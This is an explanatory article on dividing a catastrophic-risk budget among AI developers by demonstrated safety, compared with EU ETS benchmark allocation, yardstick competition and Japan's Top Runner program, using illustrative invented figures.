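# Performance-earned risk allowances for AI developers

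## Risk budgets and the idea of earning a larger share

A catastrophic risk budget is a limit on the total chance of catastrophe that a group of AI developers may create in a given period, usually a year. A regulator or an international body would set the limit and give each developer a share of it, called a risk allowance. One way to divide the budget is to let developers earn larger allowances, and so do more, by providing stronger evidence that their work is safe. No government has adopted a risk budget for AI. The closest working model is the EU Emissions Trading System, in which regulators set free emission allowances by the performance of the most efficient plants.

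Safety rules in other industries often limit the risk from each machine or site. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives two examples. US aviation rules allow at most one failure per billion flight-hours that would prevent a safe flight and landing. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Neither rule limits the number of flights or plants, so if the number of plants doubles, the country's total risk can double even if every plant complies.

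That is a reasonable way to regulate harm that stays local. It fits less well where one accident or act of misuse could hurt people everywhere, because the public then bears the sum of every company's risks. That sum can also rise without anyone noticing. Ziosi and colleagues report that many AI developers now judge a new model by its marginal risk, meaning how much it changes the risk relative to a baseline, which may be a competitor's model or the company's own previous one. They describe a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which each step looks small while the absolute level of risk keeps rising.

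A risk budget first sets the total risk allowed, but that total restrains nobody until someone divides it into limits for individual companies. Each developer decides how large a model to train and how widely to release it, and under an undivided budget each would have a reason to use up the budget before its rivals did. If a regulator then found that the total had been exceeded, it would have no basis for telling any particular company to stop.

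### From risk tolerance to a budget

The idea has roots in nuclear engineering. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces the first formal frameworks for technological risk to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial nuclear power. The paper also distinguishes risk tolerance, the amount of risk that a society or a person will withstand, from a risk threshold, the level above which someone must act.

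*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a developer treat its risk tolerance as a budget and allocate it among the capabilities it wants to build. A company that wants a better coding model, for instance, might set aside a larger part of its budget for the risk that criminals use the model in cyberattacks. The tolerance is preferably a probability multiplied by a severity per unit of time, such as a maximum yearly chance of a given amount of economic damage. Where nobody can quantify the severity, a described scenario with a numerical probability will do.

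A developer applies the budget using paired indicators. One measures danger, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skill, and the other measures protection, such as how well the company guards the model against theft. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a model that scores 60% on a hacking benchmark must be protected by a specified level of security, which keeps the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. If the developer cannot provide the required protection, it must pause development until it can.

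All of this happens inside one company. *CENTRY* (2026), a recent framework, also applies within a single organisation, which splits a risk budget among an AI system's datasets, hardware and models and continually checks that the measured risk stays within the total. Sharing one budget among rival companies uses the same arithmetic, but an outsider has to divide it. Campos and colleagues argue that regulators should, in principle, set the total risk tolerance through democratically legitimate processes, much as the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than any airline or manufacturer, sets the acceptable rate of catastrophic failure in American aviation.

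### The argument over numbers

A risk budget requires someone to express AI risk as a number, and people who work on AI safety disagree about whether that is wise. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, beyond which a system poses too much risk. A risk threshold is defined directly by the probability and size of harm that would be too much. The paper describes risk thresholds as more principled but harder to apply reliably, and concludes that they should inform decisions without determining them.

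Much of the case for numerical risk limits rests on the weaknesses of the alternative, capability thresholds. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that a capability test shows whether an ability exists, but not how likely anyone is to use it for harm or how bad the harm would be. Two companies with equally capable models can create very different risks if one vets its users and the other publishes the model for download. Capability thresholds also cannot be added up or divided among developers. "Meaningful uplift" to a weapon-maker may be a sensible warning line for one model, but a regulator could not allocate 40% of it to a developer. Stating a number also lets outsiders see when a company relaxes it, a benefit that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) stresses.

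The first doubts concern measurement. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* summarises a discussion held during the 2025 AI Action Summit, where participants noted that advanced AI systems are new, change constantly, have a short record of incidents and can be used for almost any purpose. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. That is partly fair, but nuclear engineers could at least list the ways a reactor might fail. Participants also warned that a probability can hide the value judgement behind it. Ziosi and colleagues also warn of false precision, because a single score compresses uncertainty that a decision-maker ought to see.

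Experts in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) wanted thresholds that outsiders can verify and governments can enforce, and they cautioned that companies may underestimate their risks, deliberately or not, to stay below them. A shared budget would strengthen that incentive, because a company could do more by lowering its estimate.

Events since 2024 have not settled the dispute. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define thresholds for intolerable risk, and 27 nations and the EU said they would define their own before the next summit (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Companies then published safety frameworks, but all twelve that Stelling and colleagues graded scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. In January 2026, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber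 Threats* still found no widely agreed criteria for when a risk becomes intolerable.

Legislators have moved closer to numerical limits on AI risk but have not set a risk budget. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU AI Act, each provider defines its own risk tiers, chiefly by model capability, and adds a safety margin for uncertainty. The provider must judge the overall risk of its model as well as each separate risk. The code sets no common numerical limit and no total across providers, and analysts at the Georgetown research centre CSET (2025) observed that providers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. California's SB 53 comes closer by specifying how large a harm counts as catastrophic. As Jackson and colleagues summarise it, the law concerns risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths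 or over $1 billion in damage. It does not specify how likely such a harm may be.

Methods for estimating risk have improved faster than the rules. Jackson and colleagues describe one approach in which analysts break an attack into steps, ask experts how much AI raises the chance of success at each, and use simulation to combine the answers into a range of expected yearly damage. Another approach uses Bayesian networks, diagrams of linked probabilities that analysts can update as evidence arrives. The most developed applications concern cyberattacks, which have some historical data for calibration, while there is almost none for loss of human control over an AI system.

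### Four invented developers

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a risk point is a one-in-a-million chance per year of a defined catastrophe. A regulator sets a risk budget of 100 points, or a 1-in-10,000 chance per year, which covers four developers.

| Developer | Activity (units) | Risk intensity (points per unit) | Risk created (points per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 1.0 | 40 |
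| B | 30 | 1.5 | 45 |
| C | 20 | 2.5 | 50 |
| D | 10 | 4.0 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | | 175 |

Activity is how much a developer does, which a regulator might measure by computing power used or systems deployed. Risk intensity is the assessed risk per unit of activity. Multiplying the two gives the risk the developer creates. D does a quarter as much as A but creates the same risk. Together, the four developers exceed the budget by 75 points, so they must cut their activity, make it safer, or do both.

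If the four risks are independent, adding the points overstates the chance of at least one catastrophe by only about a hundredth of a point. A larger problem is that the risks may not be independent. If competition pushes all four companies to cut corners, assessing each one separately could miss part of the danger. The example also assumes a single defined catastrophe, whereas real developers create several kinds of risk. Ziosi and colleagues find that company frameworks usually omit a method for combining these risks or leave it implicit.

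The figure of 100 points has no authority either. In testimony reported by PC Gamer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell put the extinction risk that humanity would accept as reasonable closer to 1 in 100 million per year, which is a hundredth of one point. Expert estimates of actual risk are far above 100 points. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks in a scenario where companies and governments adopt cost-effective protections. Even in that scenario, the estimated probability of catastrophe stayed above 10% for five of the risks. A 10% probability over five years is about 2.1% a year, or some 21,000 points. These figures describe different harms, of which extinction is the most extreme. Still, a regulator who believed the survey could keep to a budget of 100 points only by stopping nearly all the activity behind those risks, or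 by finding protections far better than the ones the experts had in mind.

The example departs furthest from present practice in its column for risk intensity. To fill it in, a regulator would start from safety evidence, meaning the tests, incident records, audits and arguments that a developer offers to show that a system's risk is low. The developer might assemble these into a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. According to Stelling and colleagues, developers making such a case for an advanced model typically argue that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm if it had one, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm. None of these arguments yields a figure like the example's 2.5 points per unit. Jackson and colleagues stress that safety cases are not meant to produce estimates of likelihood,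 and they judge existing methods insufficient for comparing risks across different systems, a comparison on which an earned share depends.

A benchmark is the level of risk per unit of activity that a regulator uses to calculate allowances, usually the level that the best performers achieve. In the example, it might be A's 1.0 point per unit.

### Ways to share out the points

The regulator could give each developer an equal 25 points, which is simple but ignores size and safety. Allocating shares in proportion to past activity would spare established businesses a shock, but would favour whoever grew before the rules arrived. An auction would sell the points to the highest bidders; a related proposal, *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), would create tradable allowances for AI computation rather than risk. The fourth method is to base shares on demonstrated safety, so that a developer's share grows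 as the evidence for its safety gets stronger.

The best argument for the fourth method is that some developers can do more with each point than others. Developer A needs one point for a unit of activity, while D needs four. With 25 points each, the four developers could carry out about 58 units of activity. If the regulator moved ten points from D to A, D would lose 2.5 units and A would gain 10. The total would rise to about 65 units, giving society more useful work for the same assessed risk.

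This assumes that a unit of A's work is worth as much as a unit of D's, which may be false if D is the only company working on, say, a neglected disease. An auction would also tend to move points towards safer developers, because A gets four times as much activity out of each point as D and can therefore bid more for it. But bids also depend on wealth and expected profit, so a rich, careless company could outbid a careful one.

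Letting developers earn a larger share by demonstrating safety also encourages them to fund safety work. Suppose C improves its safeguards and lowers its risk intensity from 2.5 to 2.0 points per unit. Even with a fixed 25 points, it could grow from 10 units to 12.5, so any enforced limit on risk gives some reward. If the improvement also raised C's share to 30 points, it could grow to 15 units. The company would then have a reason to fund safety research as a way to grow, when it might otherwise see that research as a cost.

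The same double effect magnifies mistakes. All four methods need an estimate of risk intensity, because without one the regulator cannot tell whether a company has stayed within its share. When companies earn their shares, the estimate also determines the size of the share. If assessors wrongly rate D at 2.0 instead of 4.0, a fixed share of 25 points would let it create 50 points of real risk, and an earned share of 30 would let it create 60.

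Objections to the whole idea come from several directions:

- Regulators may be unable to measure risk intensity well enough to rank developers, let alone to set shares by it.
- The safest company in a dangerous field may still be dangerous, and a benchmark drawn from its peers would reward it anyway.
- Safer developers may grow until the total risk is back where it started.
- Once permission depends on a measure, companies have reason to improve their score without improving safety.
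- Proof of safety costs money, and large developers can spread the cost over more activity.
- A company that has earned trust may attract less scrutiny and take more risk because of it.
- Some people will reject any official permission to create catastrophic risk, or expect developers to treat a ceiling as an entitlement.

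## How the EU sets free emission allowances from its most efficient plants

The EU Emissions Trading System (ETS) limits the total greenhouse gases that power stations, factories, airlines and shipping companies may emit. An operator must hand in one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide it emits, or for an equivalent amount of another greenhouse gas. Governments auction most of the allowances, but many industrial plants receive some free. The free allowances are mainly meant to prevent carbon leakage, in which production moves to countries with weaker climate rules and the emissions move with it.

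Since 2013 the EU has used benchmarks to set free allowances. Every plant that makes a given product receives the same number of allowances per tonne, a number that the European Commission derives from the plants with the lowest emissions. Efficient plants gain because they need fewer allowances for each tonne they make. Allocating by each plant's past emissions would give the most allowances to the dirtiest plants and put companies that had cleaned up early at a disadvantage. *Benchmark-based allocation in emissions trading systems* (Kuneman, Kardish and colleagues, 2022) credits benchmarks with breaking the link between a firm's own past emissions and its allowances.

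### Defining a product and measuring the plants

The European Commission first has to decide which plants make the same product. The *Commission Decision of 27 April 2011* established 54 benchmarks, 52 for products such as lime and newsprint and two for heat and fuel. In principle, each product has one benchmark, regardless of a plant's location, technology, raw materials or fuel. If coal-fired kilns had their own, easier benchmark, a company that switched to a cleaner fuel would lose allowances.

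In practice the Commission made exceptions. White and grey cement have separate benchmarks, as do colourless and coloured glass. Steelmaking is also split by method. A blast furnace now earns 1.248 allowances per tonne of hot metal, while an electric arc furnace, which mostly melts scrap, earns 0.142 per tonne of carbon steel. One reason for the split, according to Kuneman and colleagues, is that the supply of scrap limits how much steel arc furnaces can make. But they warn that separate benchmarks protect the more polluting method and weaken the incentive to abandon it.

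System boundaries determine which emissions a benchmark covers. A benchmark generally includes the direct emissions from making the product, including those from the heat used, but mostly excludes emissions from generating electricity, since power companies pay for those. Coke has its own benchmark because a steelworks that makes its own coke emits more on site than one that buys it, so each company receives allowances only for the steps it carries out. Where a product benchmark is impractical, a heat or fuel benchmark applies instead, and the plant receives allowances per terajoule of heat or fuel used.

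For the original benchmarks, industry associations collected data for 2007 and 2008 under agreed rule books, and consultants gathered more from plants that the associations had missed. Independent verifiers checked the data "to the extent necessary", and the Commission tested the results for plausibility. Carbon dioxide emissions are far easier to measure than the chance of a catastrophe, but there still wasn't enough data for some products. Some of the benchmarks were therefore engineering estimates. The Commission calculated the hot metal value from reference documents on the best available techniques, and it used similar documents for newsprint.

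Measurement has improved since then, but it still requires judgement. Operators now submit data through their national authorities, and the Commission checks the data and asks for corrections. In its latest update, the Commission left out some plants making hot metal, ammonia and five other products because nobody could attribute their emissions to each product precisely. The accounting rules can also give a plant negative emissions if it exports heat from a low-carbon fuel, and the Commission resets these to zero.

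Analysts then rank the plants from lowest to highest emissions per tonne, which produces what the EU calls a benchmark curve. The simple average of the best 10% is the starting point for the benchmark.

### Three cement plants

The European Commission's *Guidance Document n°2 on the harmonised free allocation methodology* (2024) gives the formula for a plant's preliminary allocation:

free allowances = benchmark × past activity × leakage factor × border factor

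Past activity is the median of the plant's yearly output from 2019 to 2023, so one unusual year has little effect. The leakage factor is 1 for industries at significant risk of moving abroad. For most others it is 0.3 in 2026 and falls to zero by 2030. The border factor applies to goods such as cement and steel, for which the EU is introducing a carbon charge on imports (the carbon border adjustment mechanism). The factor cuts free allowances as that charge takes effect. Under current law it is 0.975 in 2026, 0.515 in 2030 and zero from 2034.

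Suppose three plants each have a median output of one million tonnes of grey clinker, the material manufacturers grind into cement. The benchmark for 2026 to 2030 is 0.656 allowances per tonne, and the leakage factor is 1. In 2026 each plant receives 0.656 × 1,000,000 × 1 × 0.975, or 639,600 allowances.

| Plant | Emissions per tonne of clinker | Total emissions (tonnes) | Free allowances | Surplus or shortfall |
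|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.600 | 600,000 | 639,600 | +39,600 |
| Q | 0.689 | 689,000 | 639,600 | −49,400 |
| R | 0.850 | 850,000 | 639,600 | −210,400 |

Allowances cost an average of €64.74 in 2024, according to *Implementing act updating benchmark values for free allocation of emission allowances* (2026), by the campaign group Carbon Market Watch. At that price, P could sell its surplus for about €2.6 million, while R would have to spend €13.6 million to cover its shortfall. If R then cut its emissions to 0.800 per tonne, it would save €3.2 million a year and lose none of its current allocation. P would gain the same amount from an equal cut, so the reward for improving doesn't depend on a plant's starting emissions.

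Suppose a regulator applied the same formula to the four AI developers introduced earlier, with a benchmark of one risk point per unit of activity. A would get 40 points for its 40 units, and D would get 10 points for its 10. A could carry on as before, but D creates four points of risk per unit, so it could run only 2.5 units unless it became safer or bought points from someone else. Both would get the same allowance per unit. The basic EU formula has no performance weight, a multiplier that rises with demonstrated safety, so the regulator would have to add one to give A more than one point per unit.

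The past-activity figure can change during the period. From 2013 to 2020, the EU reduced a plant's allocation only if production fell by at least half. It now adjusts the allocation, up or down, when the plant's average production over the last two years differs from the baseline by 15%. The current rule matches allowances to production more closely, but it also subsidises output to some degree and gives managers a threshold to plan around.

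### How the benchmarks tighten

A benchmark from 2007 and 2008 becomes easier to meet as factories modernise, so the European Commission now updates the values every five years. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1412* (2026) sets the values for 2026 to 2030. The Commission compares each original value with the average of the best 10% of plants in 2021 and 2022. It calculates the yearly rate of improvement over those fourteen years, then applies that rate to the twenty years from 2007 and 2008 to 2027 and 2028.

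The benchmark for grey clinker follows the method exactly. The original benchmark was 0.766, and the best plants averaged 0.689 in 2021 and 2022. That is a fall of 0.077 over fourteen years, or 0.0055 a year. At that rate, the fall over twenty years is 0.110, and subtracting this from 0.766 gives the new benchmark of 0.656.

The law also requires the total cut over the twenty years to be between 6% and 50%. These limits override the extrapolation when measured progress is very slow or very fast, as they did for hot metal and newsprint. The last column below compares the benchmark with the emissions of an average plant in the best 10%, before any border factor.

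| Product | Original benchmark | Best 10%, 2021–22 | Benchmark, 2026–30 | What set the new value | Emissions covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey clinker | 0.766 | 0.689 | 0.656 | Extrapolation | 95% |
| Hot metal | 1.328 | 1.360 | 1.248 | Minimum cut of 6% | 92% |
| Newsprint | 0.298 | 0.018 | 0.149 | Maximum cut of 50% | 828% |

The best hot metal plants emitted more per tonne than the original benchmark allowed. Extrapolation alone would have raised the benchmark to about 1.374, but the minimum cut brought it down to 1.248. The original figure came from reference documents and not from a measured group of plants, so steelmakers did not necessarily get worse. The Commission also had to leave plants that make steel by direct reduction out of the calculation, although the hot metal benchmark now covers them. These plants can therefore receive allowances at the hot metal rate without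 lowering the benchmark for blast furnaces. Carbon Market Watch argues that this exemption favours established producers and outdated processes.

Newsprint has the opposite problem. The best mills reported almost no emissions, but the law allowed the Commission to cut the benchmark only by half, so these mills still get about eight times the allowances they need. Even a mill that emits five times as much as the best 10% would have allowances left over. Some of the measured progress may also come from accounting, because the ETS counts biomass as having zero emissions and a mill can lower its reported emissions by burning it. Carbon Market Watch disputes that rule.

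### What the best plants receive

The EU aims to give the most efficient 10% of plants their full allocation free and make the rest buy allowances. López Hernández describes this as what happens in *Free allocation in the EU emissions trading system*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, but the published figures do not match this. For 35 of the 52 product benchmarks, the new value is lower than the average emissions of the best 10%. For the other 17 it is higher, sometimes because of the limit on cuts and sometimes because of special rules, such as the one that sets the aromatics benchmark equal to the refinery benchmark.

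In the cement example, plant Q emits exactly the average of the best 10% and still has to buy 49,400 allowances. Only plants well ahead of that average get all the allowances they need for free. By 2030, under the current border factor, free allowances would cover 49% of Q's emissions. A typical member of the best 10% was better off until 2025, when the clinker benchmark was 0.693.

The EU has a reasonable case for setting a benchmark below the emissions rate that the best plants have achieved. The benchmarks for 2026 to 2030 use data from 2021 and 2022, and a standard that ignored all progress since then would be out of date from the start. But extrapolation assumes that improvement will continue at its old pace. If the forecast is too optimistic, a cement company has to buy extra allowances, whereas an AI developer that could not buy extra risk points would have to reduce its activity,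 even if it was the safest in the field and had taken every known safety measure.

The limit on benchmark cuts carries the opposite danger for a risk regulator. If developers found a way to reduce risk by 90% but the benchmark could fall by only half, even mediocre developers would have points to spare. They could use them to expand, and the regulator would still record everyone as within their allowances.

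### Fitting the shares into the total

The formula does not cap the total of the plants' allocations. EU law reserves 57% of allowances for auction, which limits how many can be given out free. If the preliminary allocations exceed that limit, the Commission applies a cross-sectoral correction factor, which reduces them all by the same percentage.

In the first years of benchmarking, from 2013 to 2020, the factor cut industry's free allocation by almost 14% on average. López Hernández reports that it fell from 94.27% to 78.01% over those years, with the Commission adjusting it in 2017 because of a court judgment. A clinker plant that matched the benchmark of 0.766 allowances per tonne therefore received only about 0.598 per tonne in 2020. Meeting the benchmark in those years did not guarantee full coverage, even where the benchmark matched what the best plants could do.

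The factor stayed at 100% from 2021 to 2025, so it did not reduce free allocations. The law now also lets the Commission use a buffer of 3% of all allowances before making a cut. If a cut is still necessary, the best performers are exempt. To qualify, a plant must receive more than 60% of its preliminary free allocation for products on which it emits less than the average of the best 10% of plants.

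The Commission's guidance gives an example of a plant due 100 allowances, of which 70 are for a product it makes with unusually low emissions. That plant would keep all 100, including the 30 for its other product, and other plants would absorb the whole reduction. The test for exemption uses the measured average, not the benchmark, so a clinker plant emitting 0.670 per tonne would be exempt from the correction factor but still have too few allowances to cover its emissions.

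The EU also withholds allowances from some of the worst performers. A plant whose emissions per tonne are above the 80th percentile, roughly the worst fifth, loses 20% of its free allocation unless it has an approved climate-neutrality plan. The penalty does not apply if the product concerned accounts for 20% or less of the plant's free allocation. If plant R were in the worst fifth and had no plan, its allocation would fall from 639,600 to 511,680, and its bill at the 2024 price would rise from €13.6 million to €21.9 million. An approved plan would restore the full amount before R had cut any emissions. A plant can also lose 20% if it ignores the recommendations of an energy audit, but a plant subject to both penalties still loses only 20%.

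These provisions are the closest the ETS comes to the performance weights a risk regulator might use. They make a plant's allowances per tonne depend on its own record, but only for the best and worst plants, and the exemption for the best matters only in years when the correction factor applies.

### The fight over the 2026 values

New data tightened the benchmarks in the latest update. López Hernández reports that the new values would reduce free allocation in 2026 by more than 16% on average compared with 2021. The heat and fuel benchmarks fell by 34% each. According to EcoPolitic's *The European Commission has presented new benchmarks for CO₂ emissions*, free allowances would cover about 75% of companies' emissions.

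Energy-intensive companies had asked the Commission in February to suspend further cuts. Italy wanted to freeze the old values until a wider reform of the ETS, and Czechia, Greece, Poland and Romania later made the same request. Estonia, France, Germany and Spain objected more narrowly to the heat and fuel values, arguing that costs would rise too far at a time of very high energy prices and global competition. Environmental groups disagreed, and Carbon Market Watch welcomed the Commission's refusal to freeze the benchmarks.

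The Commission made concessions elsewhere. It continued to count emissions from electricity use in 14 benchmarks to encourage factories to switch from fuel to electricity. This raised the benchmarks' values and was worth around €4 billion over five years, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission revises benchmark values*. Carbon Market Watch objected that some of the companies already receive public compensation for higher electricity costs and could be paid twice.

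On 15 June, 17 member states voted for the update, five voted against and five abstained. Makuch (2026) reported in *EU countries back controversial ETS benchmark update after concessions* that the Commission had promised in return to review its method and provide more free allowances. The Commission adopted the regulation on 26 June.

The argument over heat and fuel raises a problem of comparison that AI regulators would also face. Each benchmark covers very different processes, so the best performers may be plants with easier work to do. A factory that needs only warm water may be able to run on electricity, while a ceramics kiln needs far higher temperatures. The benchmarks may therefore be less generous than they look. The heat benchmark of 31.2 allowances per terajoule is more than four times the average of the best 10% of plants, and the fuel benchmark of 28.1 is nearly three times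 the equivalent average. Spain's industry minister asked for separate levels for different temperature ranges, arguing that the existing benchmarks did not reflect the diversity of processes.

On 17 July the Commission proposed a broader revision of the ETS and a separate regulation on heat and fuel. HSF Kramer's *EU ETS review* (2026) estimates that the separate regulation would provide about €6 billion in extra free allowances between 2026 and 2030. The broader revision would extend free allowances for cement, steel and other goods subject to the border charge until 2038, instead of ending them in 2034. If the broader revision becomes law, plants P, Q and R will keep more free allowances than they would under the current border factors.

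The Commission also wanted companies to do more in return for free allowances, so it proposed releasing 80% of a company's allocation only after the company had provided a decarbonisation plan. The climate commissioner, Wopke Hoekstra, said that "free allocation does not mean free cash" (S&P Global, 2026). *EU countries clash over free carbon permits in ETS overhaul* (Makuch, 2026) reports that three diplomats described such conditions as the biggest source of friction among member states. The environmental federation EEB thought the conditions too weak, and objected in *Commission caves to industrial laggards, weakening EU carbon market* that companies could keep receiving allowances without investing seriously in cleaner production.

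The separate regulation has moved faster. In November, Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement on it, though both still had to adopt it formally. EUbusiness' *EU institutions agree new rules for free carbon allowances* (2026) puts the increase at about 120 million allowances, worth more than €10 billion, for 2026 to 2030. The Commission will set separate fuel benchmarks for different sectors, with ceramics among the main beneficiaries. The agreement aims to provide the increase without triggering the correction factor, so that other industries do not have to give up allowances.

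The broader revision is still under negotiation. On 17 November, Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026) reported on a leaked compromise that would further protect industry from rising carbon costs. Environmental groups warned that its concessions on free allowances and international carbon credits could undermine the EU's 2040 climate target. Throughout, governments have kept the principle of basing the benchmark on the best plants, but have bargained over which plants to compare and how quickly the result must affect companies.

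### Whether benchmarks have reduced emissions

Emissions covered by the ETS had fallen to less than half their 2005 level by 2025. That fall alone does not show that benchmarks caused much of the reduction, because the total includes power stations, which receive almost no free allowances. The cap and the carbon price also affected factories throughout the period.

Economic theory predicts that how allowances are handed out should make little difference to whether a company cuts emissions. Plant P can sell any allowance it saves, and plant R can avoid buying one, so both gain the market price. On this view, the cap determines total emissions and the benchmark determines who pays. Kuneman and colleagues give reasons why real companies may behave differently. Some behavioural research finds that managers care more about avoiding a loss than about making an equal gain from selling spare allowances,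 so a plant with a comfortable surplus might make less effort than one facing a bill. Free allowances can also protect the profits of carbon-intensive factories and delay their replacement.

Carbon Market Watch, which campaigns against free allowances, notes that governments gave away nearly 500 million of them in 2024, worth over €32 billion. It also says the European Court of Auditors, which examines EU spending and policy, has confirmed that free allocation hampers decarbonisation. The auditors' criticism, as the group reports it, concerns free allocation as a whole. The criticism supports making companies pay for more of their emissions, but it does not show that benchmarks work worse than basing free allowances on past emissions.

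The benchmark data show that emissions per tonne at the best clinker plants fell by about 10% in fourteen years, or 0.7% a year, which is slow for an industry under pressure to decarbonise. This figure covers only the leading plants, and rising fuel prices or ordinary modernisation could have produced the same improvement. To isolate the effect of benchmarks, researchers would need to compare similar plants with and without them. The EU offers few such comparisons because the same allocation rules have applied across all member states since 2013.

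## Comparing developers with one another or with a fixed standard

A plant among the EU's most efficient 10% helps to set its own benchmark. If it cuts its emissions, the group's average falls, and the plant faces a slightly harder target at the next update. Where many plants make the same product, each has little influence on the average. With only ten AI developers, the effect could be large enough to make the leader hesitate to improve.

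Economists faced a version of this problem in regulating monopolies. If a regulator sets a water company's price to cover the company's own costs, the company has little reason to cut them, because its price would fall too. In *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, Shleifer (1985) proposed paying each firm a price that depends on the costs of other, identical firms, so that a firm that cuts its own costs keeps the saving.

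### How yardstick competition works

In Shleifer's model, each firm is a monopoly in its own area. It can lower its cost per unit by spending money on improvements. The regulator waits to see what every firm's costs turn out to be, then sets two payments:

price for a firm = average unit cost of all the other firms

lump sum for a firm = average spending on improvements by all the other firms

The firm's profit is therefore:

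profit = (price − own unit cost) × quantity sold − own spending + lump sum

Nothing the firm does can change its price or its lump sum. If it sells a million units, cutting its unit cost by one cent earns it $10,000, so it will make any improvement that achieves the cut for less than that. Society would want the same improvements, since they save more than they cost. Because the firms are identical, they all end up with the same efficient cost. The price then equals each firm's unit cost, the lump sum covers its spending on improvements, and no firm makes an excess profit. The regulator doesn't need to know in advance how cheaply a firm could operate.

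The result depends on strong assumptions. The firms must be alike, or differ only in ways the regulator can observe and adjust for, and they must not coordinate. The regulator must also stick to the price when a firm with high costs faces bankruptcy, since a firm that expects a rescue has less reason to cut costs. Shleifer compares the scheme to how Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, began paying hospitals a fixed amount for each type of case in the 1980s.

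A risk regulator could use risk intensity instead of unit cost and set each developer's benchmark at the average intensity of the others. In the running example, developer A's benchmark would be the average of 1.5, 2.5 and 4.0, or 2.67 points per unit.

| Developer | Own risk intensity | Benchmark (average of the others) | Allowance before correction | Allowance within a budget of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
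| A | 1.0 | 2.67 | 106.7 | 44.1 |
| B | 1.5 | 2.50 | 75.0 | 31.0 |
| C | 2.5 | 2.17 | 43.3 | 17.9 |
| D | 4.0 | 1.67 | 16.7 | 6.9 |
| Total | | | 241.7 | 100 |

If A lowers its intensity to 0.8, its benchmark stays at 2.67, while the benchmarks of the other three fall by about 0.07. A's benchmark is the most generous of the four, mostly because there are so few developers rather than as a reward for its safety. Leaving the safest developer out of an average of four raises the average a lot. In an industry of a hundred developers, all the benchmarks would be nearly the same.

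The uncorrected allowances add up to far more than the budget, so the regulator would have to scale them all down to about 41% of their original size. This changes the incentives a little. If C improves from 2.5 to 2.0, its own benchmark stays the same but the others' benchmarks fall, so C's allowance within the budget rises from 17.9 points to 19.0. C gains because it can do more with each point, and it also takes about one point from its rivals.

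Such a contest gives the developers a reason to collude. In Shleifer's original scheme, firms could agree to let their costs rise together and receive higher prices. A fixed risk budget prevents the simplest form of this collusion. If all four developers became 20% riskier, their uncorrected allowances would rise by 20%, but the correction would cancel the increase and each would have to do less. They could still agree not to compete for one another's points, and save the money they would have spent competing. Such agreements are easier to keep among a few companies that deal with each other often. They could also be hard to distinguish from useful cooperation, since AI companies have sometimes collaborated on safety evaluations.

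### Following the leader

With only four developers, a benchmark based on the best 10% is based on A alone. A's benchmark of 1.0 gives it exactly the 40 points it needs. If A lowers its intensity to 0.8, it has eight points to spare until the next update. The benchmark then falls to 0.8, and A receives 32 points and needs all of them. Economists call this tightening of a target after good performance the ratchet effect.

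A might still want to improve, because the tighter benchmark also hurts any direct competitors. B's allowance would fall from 30 points to 24, which would cut its maximum activity from 20 units to 16. But a regulator should not count on rivalry to cancel the ratchet. It could reduce the problem by measuring the leader against the second-best developer. A's benchmark would then be 1.5, and A's own progress could not tighten it unless B improved as well.

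Japan's Top Runner program, which began in 1999, bases energy-efficiency targets on the most efficient products already on the market. It covers about 30 kinds of product, including refrigerators, vending machines and cars. Officials divide each kind into categories by size, function or other features. In each category, they use the most efficient model on sale as the starting point for a target, which they can tighten if they expect the technology to improve. Manufacturers usually have three to ten years to meet the target.

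Each manufacturer has to meet the target on a sales-weighted average of its products in a category. It can keep selling an inefficient refrigerator if it also sells enough efficient ones. If a company misses the target, the economy ministry can issue a recommendation, publicise the failure and eventually impose a fine.

The ministry's figures for some of the first targets show large improvements:

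| Product | Period | Improvement expected | Improvement achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Televisions (cathode-ray) | 1997–2003 | 16.4% | 25.7% |
| Air conditioners | 1997–2004 | 66.1% | 67.8% |
| Refrigerators | 1998–2004 | 30.5% | 55.2% |
| Computers | 1997–2005 | 83.0% | 99.1% |

These figures do not show how much of the improvement would have happened anyway. Manufacturers beat the refrigerator target by so much that it was probably too easy, even though it started from the best product on the market. The problem is clearer with computers, because the program measured their power use relative to their calculating speed. Faster chips therefore improved the score even if a computer used as much electricity as before.

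An AI regulator could make the same mistake by measuring activity in computing power. If D used twice as much computing power to build an equally dangerous model, its assessed intensity would fall from 4.0 to 2.0 while its risk stayed at 40 points.

Standards that vary by category can also encourage companies to change their products to qualify for an easier target. Japan's fuel-economy targets become easier in steps as a car's weight increases. *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (2018), by Koichiro Ito and James Sallee, estimated that manufacturers had made about 10% of cars heavier in response, by an average of 110 kilograms. AI developers would have a similar incentive to change their models if one type faced an easier benchmark than another.

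### Too few developers to compare

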